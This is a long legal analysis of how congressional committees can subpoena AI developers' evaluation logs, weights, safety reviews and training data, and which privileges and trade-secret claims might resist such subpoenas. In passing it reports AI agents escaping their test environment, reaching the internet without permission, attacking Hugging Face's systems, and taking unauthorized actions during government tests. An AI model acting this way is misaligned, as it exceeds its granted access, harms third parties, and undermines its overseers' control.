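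Nobody seriously doubts that emails and other electronic documents count as "papers" under the contempt statute. Logs and safety reviews fit the wording too, since people can read them. In October the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) told President Trump that the Presidential Records Act required him to preserve any prompts his staff had sent to chatbots for official work, together with the answers. That Act has its own broad definition of records, so their argument doesn't settle what "papers" means in the contempt statute.

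A model's weights are a long series of numbers that mean nothing to a reader and work more like a machine than a document. A court might still call the file a record, or it might apply the principle that courts resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The Senate would have a better argument in a civil suit, because *Senate actions*, the U.S. Code section on its subpoenas, covers "documents or other materials of any kind."

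A committee would also have to explain why it needed the weights when test results might answer its questions. It could copy them easily, since a model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up about two terabytes. But it would need expensive computers to run the model, and strong security, because anyone who stole the files could run it too.

### Copies outside the company

A committee can also seek records from organizations other than the developer. Hugging Face should have its own records of the attack on its systems. Irregular, the contractor that ran Anthropic's test environment, also evaluated OpenAI's models and found another case in which models reached the internet after being told they had no access. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorized actions during its tests. The institute is part of the British government,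 so a committee could only ask for its records.

Other evaluators gained more access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

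These terms govern what the evaluators publish, and a private contract does not cancel a legal duty to answer a subpoena. A committee could therefore demand an evaluator's notes and the unredacted draft of its report. It might not get many of the underlying logs that way, because an evaluator who reads files on a developer's computers may keep few copies. Developers give this access voluntarily, and they may give less of it if they expect Congress to collect whatever the evaluators see.

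Cloud providers hold far more data, but they are a less promising source. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts them from disclosing their customers' stored content, and its exceptions do not clearly include a congressional subpoena. Developers may also have encrypted that content. A committee would usually do better to subpoena the developer, which has the right to retrieve its own files.

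Current and former employees can testify about what they saw, even if they have signed confidentiality agreements. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October could describe how the company monitored its models, and a subpoena would help protect them from a claim that they had volunteered company secrets. Former employees are a poor source of logs, since most should no longer have company files.

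### Developers abroad

A committee can serve a subpoena anywhere in the United States, but it has no reliable way to compel a foreign citizen or company abroad. Federal law lets courts summon American nationals and residents who are abroad, but not foreign citizens living there. It does not give committees this power directly.

A committee can subpoena a foreign developer's American subsidiary, which must produce the records it controls. But a sales office will rarely control its parent's training data or safety reviews, so a committee would have trouble getting internal records from DeepSeek in China or Mistral in France. Both have released the weights of some models, so American researchers can test those models, but they cannot reconstruct the companies' own tests from the weights.

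Congress can more easily get documents from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, because its parent company, Alphabet, is American and can order it to hand over its files. Alphabet might object that British law restricts some disclosures, but it could not avoid being served with a subpoena.

### Preservation, destruction and false statements

A subpoena is of little use if the recipient has already deleted the records. On 12 November 2026 Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies, including the mining company USA Rare Earth, to preserve anything that might be relevant to the committee's oversight. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026), she told private recipients to preserve all such material in their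 "possession or control" and warned that ignoring the letter might count as deliberate obstruction.

As a minority member, Lofgren could not compel anyone to comply, but companies have good reason to take such letters seriously. In *Advice For Responding To Minority Preservation Letters*, Cooke, Sokolove and Schenk (2026) explain that a duty to preserve records usually begins when an investigation is pending or reasonably foreseeable. Members often ask companies to keep both new and existing records, and some have asked for written confirmation. The three lawyers advise companies to record their decisions about what to keep, because investigators may later examine those decisions.

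To preserve records, an AI developer may have to turn off automatic deletion of test logs, security alerts and employees' messages. It should also keep the test environment's settings, because a transcript can be hard to interpret without knowing which tools and permissions the model had.

Destroying evidence can bring a heavier sentence than refusing to produce it. Contempt carries at most twelve months. Corruptly obstructing a committee's inquiry carries up to five years, and corruptly destroying a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, including one before Congress, carries up to twenty, even if the proceeding has not begun. But in 2005 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, partly because the jury could convict without linking the firm's shredding of documents to any particular proceeding it foresaw. A developer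 would therefore have a good defense if it deleted old logs on its usual schedule before the break-ins became public, but a much weaker one if it deleted the Hugging Face logs now, after months of letters and a Senate hearing.

Congress can also treat the destruction of subpoenaed documents as contempt. In *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed the Senate to punish a lawyer who had let others remove and destroy papers under subpoena.

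False statements are a separate crime from contempt. A witness who lies under oath can face a perjury charge, but federal law also punishes some unsworn lies to Congress with up to five years in prison. That law covers knowingly false answers on important points in an investigation authorized by a committee or subcommittee. It would probably apply to OpenAI's answers to Hawley's subcommittee, but probably not to its reply to Casar, because he and the other members were writing for themselves. A new chair could therefore bring OpenAI's answers under this law by sending the same questions again on a committee's behalf, even without a subpoena.

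### What expires on 3 January 2027

House committees draw their powers from rules that each new House adopts. When a House ends, its committees lose the authority to enforce their demands. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this in 2008, when the House Judiciary Committee was suing Harriet Miers, a former White House counsel, over a subpoena. The court declined to speed up the appeal, partly because that House and its subpoenas would expire before the courts could finally resolve the dispute.

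The House has made special arrangements to continue particular cases. Its January 2025 rules package gave the chair of the Judiciary Committee "continued subpoena and litigation authorities," according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. The House would have had less need to do this if the old subpoenas had remained in force. It had already deleted some text clarifying how lawsuits continue from one Congress to the next (Congressional Research Service, 2023), so the incoming majority may want to write explicit language for any case it plans to continue.

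OpenAI and the other recipients of Jordan's subpoenas will probably no longer have to give the House their new messages with foreign governments after 3 January, unless the new House renews the subpoenas. The House can keep the documents it has already received. A company that deleted the rest because it expected a new subpoena could still face an obstruction charge.

The two-year limit also gives a developer a reason to delay. If a House committee subpoenaed the GPT-5.6 Sol logs in October 2028, OpenAI would have to hold out for only about three months. A committee that issued the same subpoena in February 2027 would have almost two years to negotiate, vote and go to court.

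## Privileges and constitutional objections to a subpoena

An AI developer that thinks a congressional subpoena violates its rights usually can't ask a judge to block it. It has to refuse first and argue its case when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. Attorney-client privilege is the objection most likely to matter for internal safety reviews, but courts haven't settled whether Congress has to respect it. Congress must respect constitutional rights, but they protect little of what a developer holds.

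### Refusing first

The rule comes from *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975). The Fund was an antiwar nonprofit that ran coffeehouses near military bases and helped publish underground newspapers for soldiers. In May 1970, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the Fund's account records from its bank. Three days before the records were due, the Fund sued the subcommittee's chairman, James Eastland, nine other senators, the subcommittee's chief counsel and the bank. It argued that the records would expose its donors, who would then stop giving, and that the subcommittee only wanted to harass it for its opinions.

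The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Fund under the Speech or Debate Clause, under which members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they do as legislators. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that issuing a subpoena is a legislative act if the inquiry concerns a subject on which Congress could legislate. Once a court finds that a subpoena meets this test, the members are immune from suit, and the court can't weigh the plaintiff's First Amendment rights against the needs of the inquiry or examine the senators' motives. Burger noted that the Fund's lawsuit had already held up the subcommittee for almost five years.

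The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this rule in *de la Torre v. Cassidy* on 31 July 2026. Ralph de la Torre, the hospital executive whom the Senate had referred for prosecution, had sued the committee and 20 of its members. According to the opinion, he conceded that the subpoena was valid when issued but argued that it lost its legislative purpose once his lawyer's letter invoked the Fifth Amendment. After that, he argued, the senators knew he would tell them nothing and only wanted to humiliate him in public.

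Judge Patricia Millett, writing for a unanimous panel, called this argument "not even colorable," or too weak to be taken seriously. An inquiry can be legitimate even if a witness gives it no information, and the senators' motives didn't matter. De la Torre also complained that dismissing his suit left him no way to get before a judge. Millett answered that he could have claimed the Fifth Amendment at the hearing, and could still raise a constitutional defense if prosecutors charged him.

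Millett noted one exception, which is that a recipient can still ask a court to quash a subpoena that never had a legitimate legislative purpose. This is unlikely to help OpenAI resist a subpoena for the GPT-5.6 Sol logs, since Congress could plainly pass a law on how companies test AI models. According to Gibson Dunn, congressional subpoenas are subject to "virtually no pre-enforcement review" in most circumstances.

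Refusing to comply with a subpoena is risky. In *United States v. Navarro* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel held that someone who deliberately defies a valid subpoena is guilty of contempt even if he honestly believed the law excused him. Just Security's *The Scope of Executive Privilege* criticizes this rule because a recipient often has to refuse in order to get a ruling on an objection. Since good faith is no defense, many recipients will comply with subpoenas they believe are invalid. The risk is smaller if Congress brings a civil suit, because the judge rules on the objections first and the recipient can then comply, but Congress chooses how to enforce the subpoena.

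### When someone else holds the records

A developer may get a court hearing earlier if the committee subpoenas its records from another organization. The Fund was in this position. It couldn't refuse a subpoena addressed to its bank, and a bank has little reason to risk contempt for a customer. The Supreme Court therefore agreed that the trial court was right to hear the case, at least to check whether the subpoena had a legislative purpose.

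Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by two colleagues, added that the Speech or Debate Clause bars suits against legislators and their aides, but that courts can still review the subpoena itself. But the Fund had sued in Washington, where it couldn't properly serve the New York bank, so the only defendants left were the senators and their lawyer, who were immune.

Later plaintiffs got courts to hear their objections by suing the company that held the records. In 2019 Donald Trump sued his accounting firm, Mazars, and two banks to keep them from giving his financial records to House committees. The companies took no position, the committees joined the cases to defend their subpoenas, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2020. In 2022 the Republican National Committee sued both the House committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol and Salesforce, a software company that handled the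 party's mass emails. A judge dismissed the claims against the committee, then considered and rejected those against Salesforce. An appeals court later set the decision aside because the committee had withdrawn its subpoena.

These suits rarely succeed, and they must be filed early. Gibson Dunn's *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* (2025) lists a failed attempt by Katherine Friess, a lawyer for Trump, to quash a subpoena to AT&T. It also lists a suit by Taylor Budowich, a former Trump spokesman, to make Congress return documents that J.P. Morgan had already produced. The Speech or Debate Clause barred his claims.

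If a committee subpoenaed METR, the research group that examined OpenAI's tests, for its copies of OpenAI's records, OpenAI could sue METR to block the disclosure. OpenAI would have to learn about the subpoena in time, so a contract requiring METR to give notice would help. It would also need a legal ground for keeping the records secret, and a confidentiality agreement alone would not be enough.

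### When a safety review is privileged

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company's privilege can cover what its employees tell its lawyers during an internal investigation. But the privilege covers only the communication, not the underlying facts. An OpenAI engineer could refuse to say what she told the company's lawyers about a security alert, but the privilege would not let her refuse to say whether she saw the alert.

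Evaluation logs and training data are therefore unlikely to qualify for either protection. The logs record what happened during a test, and most exist before any lawyer looks at them. Sending them to a lawyer or attaching them to a legal memo doesn't make them privileged.

An internal safety review that lawyers direct is harder to classify. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that an internal investigation by the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root into alleged fraud was privileged, because obtaining legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes. The privilege applied even though federal rules required contractors to have compliance programs. If OpenAI's general counsel ordered an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in to find out whether OpenAI was liable, the company could rely on this decision even if it also used the findings to improve its security.

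Judges have been less willing to protect technical reports on cyberattacks. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give customers suing it a report by the security firm Mandiant on a data breach. Capital One's lawyers had overseen the report, but the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. In 2021 a judge in Washington, D.C., ordered the law firm Clark Hill to disclose an outside report on a hack of its systems. The report included security advice, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

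A technical account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment would resemble these reports. A company would have an even weaker claim of privilege over a risk assessment that its own safety policy requires before each release, because it would write the assessment whether or not a lawyer was involved. OpenAI would probably struggle to withhold its whole review of the model it released in February 2026 without the prescribed safeguards, though it could claim privilege over any passages that contain legal advice.

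A company can also lose attorney-client privilege by sharing a document. If OpenAI gave a lawyer's memo to an outside evaluator who was not helping the lawyer give legal advice, it would usually lose the privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose, since it often remains when a company shares a document with someone who is not its opponent in litigation.

### Why Congress says it can ignore the privilege

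Congress has long maintained that common law privileges, such as attorney-client privilege, bind courts but not its committees. Rapallo (2022), who used to work for the House Oversight Committee, sets out the argument in detail in *House Rules*. Judges developed these privileges through their decisions, whereas the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, and Rapallo argues that a rule made by judges can't override a power granted by the Constitution. On this view, a committee must respect a witness's constitutional rights but may decide for itself whether to accept a common law privilege.

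Both chambers have declined to give up this discretion. In 1857, when Congress passed the criminal contempt statute, the House and Senate each rejected an amendment to protect communications with lawyers, and they rejected similar proposals in 1954.

In practice, committees usually accept valid claims of privilege. Before deciding, a committee may consider how much it needs the document, whether it could get the information elsewhere, and whether a court would accept the claim. It can ask for a privilege log, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it, or inspect a sample of the documents in private.

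When committees have insisted, companies have often given in. In 2007 the House Oversight Committee was investigating the killing of four Blackwater security guards in Fallujah, Iraq. The company claimed privilege over several documents but let the committee see them after receiving a subpoena and a threat of contempt. Two years later the same committee demanded legal documents about Bank of America's takeover of Merrill Lynch, for which the bank had received $20 billion in public money. The bank's lawyer acknowledged that the committee had the final say. The chairman, Edolphus Towns, refused to withdraw the demand, and the bank eventually produced privileged material, including lawyers' notes.

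A few trial courts have supported Congress's position. In 1977 Gulf Oil asked a judge to stop Westinghouse from giving a House subcommittee Gulf's communications with its lawyers. The judge found that the inquiry was valid and left the privilege question to the subcommittee, which unanimously rejected Gulf's claim. In a later case, the insurer Provident asked a federal court in Tennessee to stop a Senate subcommittee from getting one of its memos. The same court had already ruled in a private lawsuit that the memo was privileged, but the judge said that ruling was "certainly not binding on the Congress of the United States."

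Companies often worry more about private lawsuits than about the committee, because a company that voluntarily gives Congress a privileged document may have to give it to private plaintiffs as well. For AI developers, those plaintiffs include authors and publishers suing over training data, who would like to see what the developers' lawyers said about using copyrighted books.

Rapallo explains that a company can reduce this risk by showing that Congress forced it to comply. After tobacco companies gave privileged documents to a House committee in the 1990s, courts generally required the companies to show that they had contested the demand and tried to negotiate, not just sent a letter expressing concern. An AI developer therefore has a reason to resist even if it expects to lose. In 1999 the District of Columbia's bar association advised lawyers that they may produce a client's confidential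 documents once they have raised every legitimate objection and the committee has threatened contempt.

### A sentence in *Mazars*

In *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court set out factors for judging congressional subpoenas for a sitting president's personal papers. Summarizing the general limits on congressional subpoenas, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that recipients "have long been understood to retain common law and constitutional privileges." He gave communications with a lawyer as an example.

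Roberts's sentence doesn't bind later courts because it is dictum, a remark that wasn't needed to decide the case. Trump had not claimed attorney-client privilege over the records, so neither side had reason to argue about whether Congress must respect it.

Roberts also had little support for his account of history. His only source on attorney-client privilege was three pages of a 2003 Congressional Research Service report on congressional subpoenas and contempt. The cited section describes a dispute from the Whitewater investigation over a Senate committee's demand for a White House lawyer's notes of a meeting with President Clinton's private lawyers. Clinton claimed that the notes were privileged, but turned them over when the Senate agreed that this would not waive the privilege elsewhere. The day after the ruling, Point of Order's *Mazars and Common Law Privileges Before Congress* (2020)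 objected that the Senate had not conceded through this agreement that the privilege applied in Congress. Jim Leach, a House committee chairman during the dispute, had said that "a privilege that never came into being" cannot be waived.

Lawyers for companies still saw an opportunity. Inside Political Law's *The Supreme Court's Mazars Decision Contains a Significant Suggestion* (2020) argued that Roberts may have "dramatically weakened" the leverage of committees that demand privileged documents. Just Security's *Supreme Court's Trump v. Mazars Ruling Gave Attorney-Client Privilege a Boost* agreed with the critics about the history but expected the sentence to matter. Seven justices had joined the opinion, so a company could reasonably expect sympathetic judges.

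The D.C. Circuit generally follows the Supreme Court's dicta when the justices have considered them carefully. The justices probably didn't do so here, since they heard no arguments on the point and the report they cited doesn't support the dictum.

What it means to "retain" a privilege is also unclear. Roberts may have meant only that a witness can raise the privilege and the committee then decides. According to Just Security, the better reading is that a court could enforce the privilege against the committee. Rapallo suggests that recipients who comply with a subpoena keep the privilege for use in other proceedings. His reading fits the Whitewater agreement better than the others, but Roberts didn't mention other proceedings in that sentence.

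### What *Navarro* added

Millett repeated the point in *Navarro* on 21 July 2026, citing *Mazars* and writing that recipients of congressional subpoenas "retain common law and constitutional privileges" against government demands for information. She stated this as current law and left out Roberts's claim that it had long been understood.

Loeb, Manners-Weber and Mather (2026), in *DC Circuit Undercuts Congress's Subpoena Power*, argue that the ruling strengthens companies' claims to attorney-client privilege and work product protection. The D.C. Circuit's remark matters because disputes over congressional subpoenas usually go to court in Washington.

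But this was dictum too. Peter Navarro, a former White House aide appealing his contempt conviction, had claimed executive privilege, which comes from the Constitution and protects a president's confidential communications with advisers. Millett's remark did not mention attorney-client privilege, and she would have reached the same result without the words "common law." Baker McKenzie, a law firm that advises companies on such subpoenas, also calls it dictum and says it gives companies "some support."

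Neither remark is binding, so another panel of the D.C. Circuit could reject both. But the decisions favoring Congress come from trial courts, which don't bind the D.C. Circuit either. If the House sued to get a memo by OpenAI's lawyers, the judge would have to treat the question as open, and OpenAI would have a better argument than it would have had before 2020.

Committees still maintain that common law privileges do not "automatically limit" what Congress can obtain. The House Science Committee used those words in July 2026 with the president of a scientific organization, according to King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege*.

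*Navarro* also makes it dangerous for a company to rely on the privilege. If OpenAI withheld the memo and a court later agreed with Congress, the company's honest reliance on Roberts's statement would not be a defense to a criminal charge. OpenAI also could not withhold a whole set of records just because some contained legal advice. The *Navarro* court held that even a valid claim of executive privilege would not have excused Navarro's complete refusal, because the subpoena also covered his published book and public statements. Baker McKenzie recommends raising objections document by document.

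The court ruled in *Navarro* that only a president, or someone the president authorizes, can claim executive privilege, so AI executives who advise the president could not claim it without that authorization. On 10 August 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the president can claim it for communications with "private advisers" about presidential decisions, a theory that Baker McKenzie calls novel. The theory might cover an executive's advice to the president about AI policy, but it is unlikely to cover a company's own evaluation logs.

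### The Fifth Amendment

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that companies do not have this right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it added that a person who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if doing so might incriminate him. An AI developer therefore cannot use the Fifth Amendment to withhold its training data, evaluation logs or safety reviews.

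Executives and engineers can invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination when they testify if they reasonably fear that a truthful answer could help prosecutors charge them with a crime. Fear of losing a job or a civil suit is not enough. If a committee asked an OpenAI manager why testing continued after the security alerts in June 2026, she might be able to refuse to answer if she had reason to fear prosecution for the break-in or for hiding evidence about it. She would not need to use specific words, because the Supreme Court held in *Quinn v. United States* (1955) that a witness only has to claim the privilege in a way the committee can reasonably understand.

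But she would have to attend. The D.C. Circuit rejected de la Torre's attempt to claim the right in advance by letter, and the committee had told him he could appear and claim it in response to specific questions. Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious disease expert, did so before a Senate committee in late July 2026, repeatedly declining to answer, according to Arnold & Porter's *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms That Congressional Witnesses Must Appear* (2026).

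Congress can overcome a valid Fifth Amendment claim by granting the witness immunity. Either a majority of the chamber or two-thirds of the committee's members must vote to request a court order, and Congress must notify the attorney general at least ten days before making the request. The judge checks that Congress has followed the procedure but can't refuse because immunity seems unwise. Once the order is issued, the witness must answer, but prosecutors can't use the testimony, or any evidence they find through it, against the witness except in a prosecution for lying or disobeying the order.

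Granting a witness immunity can ruin a later prosecution. Congress gave immunity to Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, a secret scheme to sell arms to Iran and fund rebels in Nicaragua. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but the D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside in 1990 because his testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. A committee might accept that risk to find out why an AI developer's safeguards failed, but it would do well to ask prosecutors first whether they plan to bring charges. Approving an immunity request in committee takes a two-thirds vote, which usually requires support from both parties, whereas the House majority can approve a request on its own.

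### The First Amendment

AI developers could argue that the First Amendment protects their choices about training data and their models' output, much as it protects a newspaper's choice of articles. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts according to their own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same would hold if a company left those decisions to an AI system. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech.

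Even if courts accepted the developers' argument, a subpoena only requires a company to provide information. It doesn't restrict what the company trains a model on or what answers the model may give. In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the Supreme Court weighed a witness's First Amendment rights against Congress's need for his answers and ruled for Congress. Witnesses have sometimes won. In 1963 the Court reversed the contempt conviction of Theodore Gibson, a Florida civil rights leader who had refused to consult his group's membership list for a state legislative committee looking for Communists, because the committee had not shown a substantial connection between the group and Communist activity.

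A developer would have a better claim if a committee demanded its internal discussions of how a model should talk about candidates or parties. Executives might reasonably fear that members of Congress wanted to change the model's answers, and employees might hesitate to discuss the subject in writing. The claim would still be uncertain, since a judge rejected similar objections from Backpage, a classified advertising site, to a Senate subpoena about how it screened ads. The claim would be very weak for the GPT-5.6 Sol logs, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not expressing OpenAI's opinions and disclosing their commands would not discourage anyone from speaking.

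Under *Eastland*, a subpoena recipient can't use a First Amendment claim to stop a committee in advance either. Nagy (2015), in *A New Rule on Obtaining Membership Information*, points out the odd result that people may have stronger First Amendment protection against state legislatures than against Congress, although the amendment was written with Congress in mind.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Hale v. Henkel*, the same case that denied companies the Fifth Amendment right, the Supreme Court found a grand jury's demand for a company's papers unreasonably sweeping. But a subpoena doesn't require a warrant or evidence of a crime. In 1946 the Court said it was generally enough for an agency's demand to be authorized, relevant to the inquiry and reasonably specific.

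Under *McPhaul*, OpenAI would have little chance of defeating a request for logs of every test in which a model reached the internet without permission. It could more easily challenge a demand for all of its training data by arguing that copying the data would be expensive and that most of it is irrelevant to the inquiry. Those arguments would be stronger if the committee could get its answers from a list of sources.

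A company that considers a subpoena unclear or too burdensome should tell the committee before it refuses to comply. In McPhaul v. United States, the Supreme Court held it against McPhaul that he had not raised such objections with the subcommittee, which could easily have fixed the problem.

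## Trade secret claims against a congressional subpoena

An AI developer can't refuse a congressional subpoena just because the records contain trade secrets. No statute gives it that right, and the federal appeals court in Washington has refused three times to keep companies' secrets from a committee or to restrict how Congress gets them. A developer can usually negotiate over how committee staff see the records and which parts the committee publishes. Those terms matter because a secret loses its legal protection once it is public, and the Constitution shields members of Congress who reveal one in the course of their work.

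### What counts as a trade secret

The U.S. Code (2021) definition of a trade secret covers business, scientific and technical information in any form, including compilations and computer programs. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for the western states, specifies that those other people must be able to gain economically from the information.

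The owner of a trade secret doesn't have to publish it, as a patent holder must, and can keep it indefinitely. But a competitor may lawfully work it out independently or by taking a product apart, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (2023). AI companies rely on trade secret law partly because other intellectual property law gives their technology relatively little protection, lawyers say in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

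A list of training data can qualify as a trade secret even if every source on it is public, because the definition includes compilations. A competitor would save money on experiments if it knew which sources OpenAI had combined, in what proportions, and how it had filtered them. The prices OpenAI paid for licensed archives could also qualify, but the mere fact that it used Wikipedia could not.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done so, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Neither company can now call the contents of its summary secret. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a summary may name a dataset's source and the period of collection, but that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual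 works.

xAI sued to block the California law. It argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and that developers spend heavily to find good data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. He did see a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard its appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later. A developer that wants a committee to take its claim seriously should learn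 from Bernal's criticism and explain, entry by entry, what a competitor could do with the information.

**Raw evaluation logs** mix commercially valuable information with information of little use to a competitor. The test questions are valuable while they stay private, since a developer could train its model on published questions and ruin the test. The software that runs the agents may also be secret, as may the models' full written reasoning, which a rival could use to train its own model. But a competitor would gain little from the times of the security alerts or the addresses of the computers the agents attacked. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which can see its side of the attack in its own records and had no confidentiality agreement with OpenAI.

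An internal safety review may describe an unreleased model, the design of the company's defenses, or methods that failed. Even the failed methods can be valuable to a rival, which can avoid repeating them. But the names of the executives who approved a release, and their reasons, would rarely help a competitor.

Those names might embarrass the company, but trade secret law does not protect against embarrassment. In January 2025, in a copyright suit by authors against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to keep passages about the company's use of pirated books out of the public record. He found that Meta wanted "to avoid negative publicity," not to protect information that competitors could exploit.

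### Why secrecy doesn't excuse a refusal

A trade secret is a form of property, and its owner can sue people who steal it or reveal it in breach of a duty. Ownership does not include a general right to withhold the information from investigators. The federal law that lets owners sue exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies, so a valid subpoena does not violate it.

The Trade Secrets Act gives companies less help than its name suggests. The Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code (*Disclosure of confidential information generally*), punishes federal officers and employees who disclose business secrets they learned through their work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. It also covers people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency and certain agents of the Justice Department. An offender loses his or her job and can be jailed for up to a year. The Act would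 apply to a federal employee who had tested OpenAI's models for an agency, but OpenAI itself would commit no crime under the Act by giving its own secrets to a committee.

Laws that protect business secrets from the public often make an exception for Congress. Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) describes a rule that keeps companies' submissions to an agency confidential but expressly allows disclosure to either chamber or any committee. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from people who request records, but not from Congress. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA's ABILITY TO PROTECT TRADE SECRETS FROM CONGRESS IS CONSTRAINED*, Congress used the budget law for fiscal year 1990 to add a similar exception to the secrecy rule for drug regulators, after they had resisted some of its requests. These provisions apply to agencies,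 so they don't directly settle what a private company must do, but it would be odd if a committee could get a developer's secret from a regulator and not from the developer.

### Three cases about the Federal Trade Commission

The leading decisions all concern trade secrets that companies had given to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. The agency's governing statute forbade it to "make public" any trade secrets, and companies argued that giving their secrets to Congress would violate this rule.

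In October 1975 John Moss, a California congressman, asked the FTC for data on natural gas. He first wrote as an individual member, and the agency refused, treating his letter like a request from any member of the public. He wrote again as chairman of a House subcommittee investigating the gas shortage, and the agency agreed. Ashland Oil sued to stop the FTC from handing over its estimates of the gas under its leases on federal land, which everyone in the case accepted were a valuable trade secret. Other companies did not sue, and on 28 November the FTC delivered similar data about them to the subcommittee.

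Ashland argued that Congress would inevitably leak the estimates. In *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because courts must presume that committees will act responsibly and with regard for the people affected. The company had made no substantial showing that the subcommittee would publish the data. The court did not decide what would happen if it were "evident" that Congress meant to publish it.

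Exxon, Kerr-McGee and Union Carbide had given the FTC data on their uranium holdings, including the expected yield of individual mines. A Senate subcommittee wanted the data while it considered a bill to stop oil companies from owning other fuels. The companies asked for ten days' notice before any transfer and for a promise that the subcommittee would publish nothing without a majority vote. In the D.C. Circuit's *Exxon Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), Judge George MacKinnon sympathized with the owners of information "worth millions of dollars" but refused both requests. He reasoned that a compulsory delay would obstruct Congress's inquiries and that a court should not write a committee's voting rules. He added that giving a secret to Congress is not public disclosure and therefore doesn't by itself reduce the secret's value.

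MacKinnon did insist that the FTC check that a request for trade secrets was genuine and release them only to a committee, a subcommittee, or a chair acting for one in an authorized investigation.

Two years later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980), the same court removed even modest conditions on the FTC's disclosures to Congress. A trial judge had ordered the agency to tell three insulation manufacturers immediately if Congress asked for their documents, and to verify that any request followed congressional rules. The D.C. Circuit held that the FTC's promise to give as much notice as it reasonably could was enough. Judge Patricia Wald dissented on the notice issue, writing that an owner who learns of a request too late can neither object to the agency nor negotiate with the committee.

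None of these cases involved a company defying its own subpoena. The companies had already handed over their documents or been ordered to, and the FTC was willing to share them. A developer that is itself subpoenaed has more chance to object and bargain, but its legal argument is weaker. No statute forbids it to disclose its own secrets, and the companies lost even though they could cite a nondisclosure statute. Under these decisions, a developer that gives its secrets to an agency should also expect that a committee can get them from the agency, often with only a letter from the chair.

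### Whether the courts' trade secret privilege applies

The best counter-argument is that a developer could claim the qualified privilege that courts recognize for trade secrets. The Supreme Court remarked in *Mazars* that subpoena recipients keep their common law privileges, and the D.C. Circuit repeated this in *United States of America v. Peter K. Navarro* (2026).

In an ordinary lawsuit, a company that claims the privilege must show that the information is secret and that disclosing it would harm the company. The opposing party must then show that the information is relevant and necessary to its case. The judge weighs that need against the harm. If the need is real, the judge nearly always requires disclosure under a protective order, which limits who can see the information and what they can do with it.

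It isn't clear that the remark in *Mazars* covers trade secrets. The Supreme Court's example of a common law privilege was communications with a lawyer, and Loeb and colleagues, who welcome the *Navarro* ruling, name only attorney-client privilege and work product. Trade secrets have always had weaker protection. The Supreme Court said in 1979 that the law gives them no absolute privilege. In 1975, Congress removed the whole list of privileges from a draft of the Federal Rules of Evidence, including a qualified one for trade secrets, and let judges develop the subject. The removal is therefore weak evidence that Congress opposed a trade secret privilege.

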